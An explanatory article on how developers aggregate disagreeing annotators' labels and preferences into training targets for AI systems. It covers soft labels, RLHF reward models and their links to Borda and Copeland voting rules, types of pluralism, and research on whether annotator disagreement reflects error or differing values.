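# Aggregating Disagreeing Annotators into a Target Distribution

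## What is the difference between picking a winner and keeping a distribution?

Developers train and test AI systems on human judgments. People called annotators label photographs and posts, rate answers, and say which of two responses they prefer. Annotators often disagree, so developers must decide what the system should learn from conflicting judgments. Developers usually reduce the judgments to one result, such as the label that most annotators chose or a single score for each response. They can instead keep the spread of judgments and train the system to reproduce it. The shares of labels, responses or viewpoints that the system should reproduce are called its target distribution.

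Both approaches turn many opinions into one training signal. This is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, best known for its work on elections. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that such decisions arise throughout the development of an AI system, from the choice of data to the choice of objective, and that developers usually make them implicitly or not at all.

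### A hundred annotators and three responses

A language model might give three responses to a prompt about a contested political issue. Response A argues for one side, B is neutral, and C argues for the other. A hundred annotators rank them as follows.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | C | A |

The first-choice shares are 45% for A, 20% for B and 35% for C. When the responses are compared two at a time, B and C each beat A by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 65 to 35. So A has the most first choices but loses both of its comparisons.

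Different rules will give different answers from the same hundred rankings, whether the goal is a single winner or a distribution. More than one winner is defensible. A distribution could copy the first-choice shares, but the comparisons also support other distributions.

### How judgments reach a model

The simplest judgment is a label, such as "offensive" or "not offensive" for a post. The developer usually keeps the majority label. A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each option, for example 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive".

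*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which teams build systems that predict human disagreement. In one item, Steve says "hi" and the other person replies "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is 0.5 for a rating of 1, and 0.25 each for 2 and 3. A majority label would be 1, which loses little information. Another item asks how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. The annotators gave it −1, −3, 5 and 4. All four ratings differ, so there is no majority label, and the mean is 1.25, a weak yes that none of the annotators gave. The soft label keeps all four ratings at 0.25 each, but with so few annotators, one person changing their rating can shift 25 percentage points of the distribution.

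Older statistical methods for crowd labels assume each item has one hidden true label and estimate how reliably each annotator finds it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) instead treats the distribution of annotators' labels as the target to learn.

Language models produce open-ended text, which has no fixed list of labels, so developers mostly collect comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing a good response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some early projects recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a binary signal before training. This removed the difference between slight and strong preferences before anyone combined different annotators' judgments.

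Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on such comparisons. Its classic form has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing text. The result is the starting model.
2. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a function that gives each response one score.
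3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first stage of training, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. Developers have since lengthened training by adding reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and AI judges now supply many of the comparisons that people once did. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

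The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of $y$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data, these scores would rank the responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

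The formula does not include who made each choice. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer one response and 40 firmly prefer the other. The best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The scores would be the same if all 100 annotators were identical and each picked the first response 60% of the time.

The last stage trains the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible response to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective, here for a single prompt:

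$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is the average score of the model's responses. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy of the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could produce text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

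This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. In practice nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula so that a developer can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. (Notation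 varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty weight as $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in their formulas means more drift.)

RLHF produces a distribution over responses, $\pi^*$, but the spread of that distribution depends on the choice of $\beta$ as much as on the annotators. In the example where annotators split 60 to 40, if the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ produces a policy that gives the favored response 60% of the time, just as the annotators would. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives that response about 98% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$, about 51%. The starting model matters as well. If it gave the favored response only 10% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise this to about 14%. Developers choose $\beta$ to limit drift from the starting model,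 so the match at 60% is a coincidence.

### What the distribution is over

People who speak of keeping a distribution may mean a distribution over labels, over responses or over whole reward functions.

A soft label is a distribution over labels for one item. It records the share of annotators who chose each label, but not which annotators they were. If two posts both split the annotators evenly, the soft labels do not show whether the same people were offended both times. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore ran two tasks, one to predict the shares and one to predict each annotator's label. Two of the teams predicted the individual labels first and counted them to get the shares, which cannot be done in reverse.

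A policy is a distribution over responses to one prompt. In the example, a developer might aim for a model that answers with A 45% of the time, B 20% and C 35%. A user who asks once still sees a single response, so the spread of opinion shows only across many requests.

The richest of these objects is a distribution over reward functions. Halpern and colleagues sometimes treat each annotator $i$ as having an unobserved reward function $r_i(x,y)$ that produces that annotator's preferences. A developer could keep several reward functions and give each a weight, instead of fitting one function to everybody. In the example, functions that score A above B above C would get 45% of the weight, those that score C above B above A would get 35%, and those that score B above C above A would get 20%.

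Weighted reward functions hold more information than first-choice shares. If the 20 annotators in the example who rank B first instead put A second and C last, the first-choice shares stay at 45, 20 and 35, but A now beats C by 65 to 35, where before it lost by 55 to 45. A developer who kept only the first-choice shares could not tell the two populations apart, while one who kept the weighted reward functions could recover both the shares and the comparisons.

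In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose training a separate reward model for each member of a "jury" and combining the results with an explicit formula. They concede that estimating each juror's reward function precisely may take many judgments from that person, and that one juror's scores may not be comparable with another's.

### Three kinds of pluralism

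The same roadmap defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, that is, can represent diverse values and perspectives.

*Overton pluralism* means that the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Frequencies affect only which views the response includes. For the contested prompt, an Overton-pluralistic response would set out both sides and the neutral position. Being neutral is not enough for Response B to qualify, because a bland answer may leave out both arguments.

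A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone specifies. When asked to answer as a supporter of C's side would, it gives C or something very similar. The 45 annotators on the other side are irrelevant to whether it does this well.

*Distributional pluralism* is the aim that a model give each answer as often as a stated population does, and most target distributions over responses serve this aim. A model that answers A, B and C in the proportions 45, 20 and 35 achieves this for the hundred annotators, although each answer expresses only one of the three views.

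The three aims suit different jobs. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey but a poor idea for customer support, where a company needs predictable answers. On factual questions, it can be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Standard training pursues none of the three aims explicitly. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) states that RLHF and direct preference optimization maximize averaged preferences, and that the makers of most language datasets curate them to minimize disagreement.

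### Whose distribution?

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ gives the model's answer frequencies, $P_H$ gives the human ones, and $g$ names the group of people in question. Without $g$ the claim has no definite content, because the same model can match one group and miss another.

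A predicted distribution can match a whole population while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of a population with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures still correctly predicts that half the population chooses A, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Checking each group separately would expose the error, but smaller groups contain fewer respondents, so their true shares are harder to estimate.

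Published work often doesn't specify which group of people the target distribution should represent. Wu and Bodhwani examined 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighboring areas, and only 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and a human group with real data behind it. Even a group with real data can be tiny. In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran, the same four people rated all 500 paraphrase items, so a perfect score there means matching those four people's ratings.

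The difficulty is greater for a general chatbot, since its users may live anywhere. Sorensen and colleagues ask who its target population would be but do not answer. They add that for many open-ended prompts, nobody has data on how often people would give each response. In the running example, the figures 45, 20 and 35 describe a hundred annotators. Whether they also describe the model's future users depends on how the developer recruited those annotators.

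## Is disagreement among annotators error or a difference in values?

A target distribution is worth keeping only if the annotators' disagreement is informative. In the running example, 55 of the 100 annotators prefer B to A and 45 prefer A. If the 45 prefer A because they hold a different political view, a developer has reason to preserve their share. If they misread the responses or clicked at random, preserving it trains the model to reproduce their mistakes.

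### One true label or a distribution of judgments

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is the classic method that assumes each item has one true label. It treats all disagreement as error and estimates the true labels together with each annotator's error rates, which are the chances of reporting each label given the true one. Annotators who usually agree with the others get more weight, which improves the estimates of the true labels.

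*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) compares this with a model in which each item has its own distribution of judgments. Each time someone looks at the item, they form a judgment drawn from that distribution, and they may still report it wrongly. Votes can therefore differ because people judge differently, report their judgments wrongly, or both.

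The two models can give very different answers from the same votes. Fedorova and colleagues imagine 210 workers who each report correctly 80% of the time. For one item, 110 of them give the label 1 and 100 give the label 0. If there is a single true label, 100 votes on each side cancel out and the ten left over put the odds in favor of 1 at $(0.8/0.2)^{10}$, about a million to one. If judgments vary, the question is instead what share $q$ of people judge the item to be a 1. When the observed share is $s$ and each person reports correctly with probability $a$, the estimate is

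$$q = \frac{s-(1-a)}{2a-1}.$$

Here that gives 54%. B also leads A by ten votes in the running example, so with the same error rate the single-truth model again gives odds of a million to one that B is "really" better. The distribution model corrects B's share from 55% to 58%, because random mistakes push every share toward one half.

Odds of a million to one are hard to believe, since a 20% error rate should produce about 20 dissenters among 100 annotators, give or take four, and there are 45. But this comparison may be unusually hard. Later versions of Dawid and Skene's model let error rates rise with an item's difficulty, which would make 45 dissenters unsurprising even if there is one right answer. Distinguishing error from a difference in values therefore takes evidence about why people disagreed, beyond the votes on one item.

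### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two datasets of paired responses, mostly to requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators from a pool of 189 compared each one. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000. Three to five annotators, from a pool of roughly 1,000, scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores stands in for a preference. (The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.)

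A pair counts as diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

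| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

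Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, but few of these preferences are values in a moral or political sense. Length and format are matters of taste, and annotators may interpret an underspecified prompt differently. Safety and refusal style come closest to values. They contribute to disagreement in MultiPref but hardly at all in HelpSteer2, so the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. The last row covers responses with invented facts or similar faults, which one annotator may have caught and another missed. Classifying the disagreements also takes judgment. When three of the researchers sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

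To see how reward models score diverging pairs, they then trained several on each dataset, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1-to-5 scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides. A policy trained on such scores gets nearly as much extra reward for producing the higher-scored response in a diverging pair as for producing a response that everyone prefers.

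A small gap between two responses' scores does not mark the pair as divisive, so developers cannot use these gaps to find divisive pairs and treat them separately. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a small gap picks out a divisive pair over an agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was between 0.40 and 0.49 for every single-score model they tested, including those trained on all the individual judgments. Even a perfectly fitted score would have trouble identifying divisive pairs, because a divided population and an undecided one produce the same scores.

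They address this by predicting a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so that a response people love or hate gets a high variance. On MultiPref this raised detection to 0.62, which is better than chance but far from reliable, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. AI judges, which developers use to compare models, also miss disagreement. One judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of those where annotators agreed.

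### What majority voting removes

Disagreement about hate speech is closer to a difference in values. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the annotators differed only on whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. A majority vote reduces each of these two-to-one splits to a single label, either "hate speech" or "offensive".

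The researchers call this a concentration at the boundary between the two labels. Their significance test shows that annotators split more often on posts labeled offensive (67.9%) than on posts labeled hateful (50.5%) or normal (35.5%), but not that 42.6% is more than chance would produce.

A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they did not, a gap of 22 points. A second, trained on soft labels, had the same gap. A third learned to imitate 106 annotators separately and averaged the results, and its gap was 28 points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a prediction that matches the outvoted annotator's label counts as wrong. The classifiers differed most clearly in their confidence when they got boundary posts wrong, which averaged 71% for the one trained on majority labels and 50% for the one that imitated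 individuals.

HateXplain offers some evidence on whether outvoted annotators held a different view or were careless, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of annotators who chose different labels for a boundary post and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number highlighted by at least one of them. This overlap was above one half in 58% of pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.59) as for pairs who agreed (0.57).

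So most of the annotators had not misread the post. They saw the same words but applied different thresholds. The highlights can't show whether an annotator would apply the same threshold next week, or whether the instructions made the threshold clear. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to separate differing thresholds from noise.

### Asking annotators to defend their labels

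A stronger test is to ask people for their reasons and show them those reasons again later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 items of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled every item and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without being told who had written which. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had chosen it for that item still accepted their own explanation.

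In one example, annotators judged whether the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5 follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The text says a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives no upper limit. One answered "follows" and one "contradicts", and both later rejected their own reasoning. Yet two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so whether that label is an error depends on whether the annotator who gave it or the others judge it.

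For 37.6% of the items, at least one annotator no longer stood by an explanation they had written. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that rested on such explanations, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted. Some items still had more than one valid label, with an average of 1.28 per item under the stricter rule. Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" for such legitimate differences in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), and this dataset contains both these differences and a good deal of error. Some annotators may have retracted explanations because they were persuaded, not because they had made an error, since they reread their own reasons next to everybody else's.

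Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to split labeling into parts. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt}).$$

- $\mu_j$ is the interpretation of the item that people share.
- $\delta_{ij}$ is this annotator's own stable departure from it.
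- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item.
- $\rho_i$ is the annotator's general tendency across items, such as strictness or a lack of expertise.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing influences, such as fatigue.

The function $f$ maps all this to one of the available labels. Dawid and Skene's model has no $\delta_{ij}$, so it can only represent a stable difference in interpretation as annotator error.

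Chew and colleagues modeled the chance that one annotator accepts another's label and explanation. Acceptance should depend mostly on the item if there is one shared truth, but on the judge and the particular pair of people if they hold different truths. On the model's scale, the standard deviation of acceptance was 0.97 between items, 1.08 between judges and 0.48 between pairs. The researchers interpreted this as favoring individual truths.

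The evidence is limited because items mattered almost as much as judges did, and with only four judges, one lenient person could account for much of the variation. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two people who keep accepting each other's reasoning may also share a shortcut or the same training. The framework is more useful as a guide to data collection. Separating $\delta_{ij}$ from $\sigma_{ijt}$ requires the same person to judge the same item more than once, and few datasets include repeated judgments.

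### Do people agree with themselves?

People often contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). An annotator with a fixed preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat a choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, which is also 68%. The error rate in Fedorova and colleagues' example therefore seems realistic, though this evidence comes from only ten people.

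Disagreement between annotators suggests a real difference between them only if they match their own earlier answers better than they match each other's. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored images again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own old ones, while the correlation between different people was 0.67. The annotators did differ from one another, but by less than the raw disagreement suggests. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the reverse pattern. When two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, their new scores matched each other (0.68) better than they matched either person's own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Much of the original disagreement was therefore not a lasting difference between the two people.

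Some answers have no opinion behind them, and survey researchers call these non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. It classed 57% as non-attitudes and another 32% as what psychologists call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only inconsistent scores, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

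The wording of a request also affects how annotators rate it. When annotators rated how harmful requests were, their scores for two phrasings of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version.

Repetition does not reveal when annotators interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they answered different questions. To detect this, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the instructions or test whether the same items work differently in different groups.

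### Differences between groups

If disagreement follows group lines more closely than chance would produce, carelessness is a poor explanation for it. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds this idea into a successor to Dawid and Skene's model. The model assumes that each item has one true label per group, and that an annotator either reports their own group's label or answers carelessly. In simulations where a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority, older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels as the groups diverged, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Smaller groups need more labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG got 92% of the labels right for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group that made up 10% would need more than 15 to match that.

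The simulated annotators behaved as the method assumes, so real data are a harder test. Ivey and colleagues split annotators by gender, age, race and education, trained classifiers on the cleaned labels and tested them against labels from held-out annotators. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on majority labels or on all the raw labels, and majority labels often gave better results than raw ones. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The researchers suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons that had little to do with these groups. The method would treat such disagreement as carelessness, because it assumes that everyone in a group shares one view.

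### What to keep and what to clean out

There is a strong case for a single label when a question has a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives the example of counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. If annotators count correctly 80% of the time, a model trained to match their answers will be wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote of five such annotators is right 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Voting makes things worse when most people share a misconception. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. The solution in that case is to find experts, because a soft label would only record the misconception.

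Fedorova and colleagues' tests on seven real datasets are consistent with this. Dawid and Skene's model picked the reference label more often than its distributional counterpart did on four of them, including the relevance of web search results (86% against 80%). But its probabilities were worse on six of the seven, because it gave too much probability to its wrong answers. A developer who needs one answer per item can assume that each item has one true label, but that assumption distorts the estimates for a developer who needs the share of annotators behind each label.

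Tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end of Kraus and Kroll's scale. Forcing agreement on these tasks can ruin the data. They cite a study that defined television violence so rigidly that its annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement was high, but few viewers would have classified the shows that way. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, arguing that treating disagreement as noise erases the views of marginalized people. That is a good reason to keep stable disagreement, but not labels that the annotators who gave them reject.

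A target distribution should therefore include differences that persist when people are asked again and that they can defend. Careless answers and non-attitudes should be removed before computing the shares. Ambiguous prompts and instructions should be fixed, because a distribution over two readings of a question trains the model to guess what the user meant when it could ask. Differences in taste are real, but population shares serve them poorly, because someone who likes short answers gains little from a model that is brief 40% of the time.

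Cleaning the data can also change whose views remain. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Those annotators may have been careless, but consistency doesn't prove care, since someone who gives every request the top score is also perfectly consistent. A developer could instead keep everyone, have each person repeat a few items to measure error rates, and correct the shares for those rates. The simple formula for $q$ assumes the same error rate on both sides of a question, so where permissive annotators are also less consistent, each side needs its own rate.

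## What do majority labels and averaged rewards do with disagreement?

Suppose the developer in the running example has checked all hundred annotators and they all stand by their rankings, but the developer still wants a single result. The usual ways to get one are all voting rules, even if nobody involved thinks of them as voting, and they give different results.

The simplest rule is to ask each annotator for a favorite and keep the most common answer, which is how a majority label works. Social choice theorists call this plurality. It picks A with 45 votes, although the other 55 annotators all rank A last.

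### Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda rule

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same annotators' comparisons ranks B first. The model orders responses by their Borda scores if the data are unlimited and it can assign any score to each response. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its key equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for rating tournament players in 1929.

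Take a single prompt. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare, $P(y \succ z)$ the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ the logistic function. Fitting the model means choosing the scores $r$ that minimize

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

Raising the score of one response $y$ slightly changes this loss at the rate

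$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, counting a response drawn against itself as a tie. The right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$. It equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, which proves the theorem.

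In the example, B wins 55% of its comparisons with A and 65% of those with C, an average of 60%. A wins 45% against both B and C. C wins 55% against A and 35% against B, which also averages 45%. The fit therefore gives A and C equal scores and B a score that is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405, the difference that corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley–Terry prediction |
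|---|---|---|
| B over A | 55% | 60% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |
| C over A | 55% | 50% |

The model correctly predicts each response's average win rate but gets every pair wrong. It cannot represent the majority's preference for C over A.

B has the fewest first choices, but nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support, which can give bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can sound like a "safe average" of opinion, apart from any deliberate safety training.

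The Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developer compares. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B as a fourth response. A still wins 45% against each rival, but C now faces two responses that beat it, and its average falls to about 42%. A moves ahead of C although no annotator has changed their mind. Language models easily produce many versions of one answer, so this can happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many similar responses in the set, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the developer measures similarity.

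### Taking the majority on each pair first

When several annotators have compared the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and fit the reward model to that. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this. A 55-to-45 split then enters the training data as if it were 100 to 0.

This changes the voting rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted scores now follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of others it beats by majority. This follows from the equation for the Borda score. If every $P(y \succ z)$ is either 0 or 1, a response's average win rate is its number of majority wins divided by its number of rivals. B beats two responses, C beats one and A beats none, so the order is B, C, A. A and C are no longer tied, but the scores no longer reflect how close the votes were.

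The gap between the scores also no longer reflects how many annotators prefer B. Since B now wins every recorded comparison, any finite gap predicts too few wins for B, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stops growing only when the developer ends training or penalizes large scores. A policy trained on such scores may give B almost every time, even though 45 of the 100 annotators prefer A.

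The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda rule sometimes does not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to all the judgments puts red first, while one fitted to majority choices puts blue first. The paper calls the choice of red counterintuitive because blue is most people's favorite. But all five people rank red first or second, and two rank blue last. Which color represents the group better depends on whether a majority should get its favorite even when a large minority ranks it last.

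Standard RLHF may behave more like the Copeland rule than the Borda theorem suggests. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay only one annotator to label each pair, because a second label would double the cost. Each recorded $P(y \succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, and if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults.

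The explanation is weaker than it looks, because the winner in the recorded data may not be the winner among the annotators. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the example, B wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time ($0.55 \times 0.65$). Either A or C wins both of its comparisons 39% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the three labels form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three scores are equal. A reward model also learns from many prompts. If similar prompts each have one label from a different person, the model has to fit them all with similar scores, which should move those scores back toward Borda scores.

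### How a narrow lead becomes near certainty

As with the earlier 60-to-40 split, a small $\beta$ turns small differences in score into large differences in the policy's probabilities. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, training on the Bradley–Terry scores with $\beta = 1$ gives a policy that answers with B 43% of the time and with A and C 29% each. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy answers with B 97% of the time and with A and C less than 2% each.

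*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it preference collapse when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. In the simplest case, 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximizes the score with no penalty produces that response every time, so better data or a more accurate reward model would not help.

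The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this extreme, but it also carries that model's bias into the result. If the starting model answers with A 90% of the time and with B and C 5% each, training on the annotators' judgments with $\beta = 1$ only shifts this to 88% for A, 7% for B and 5% for C. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of drift doesn't remove this bias.

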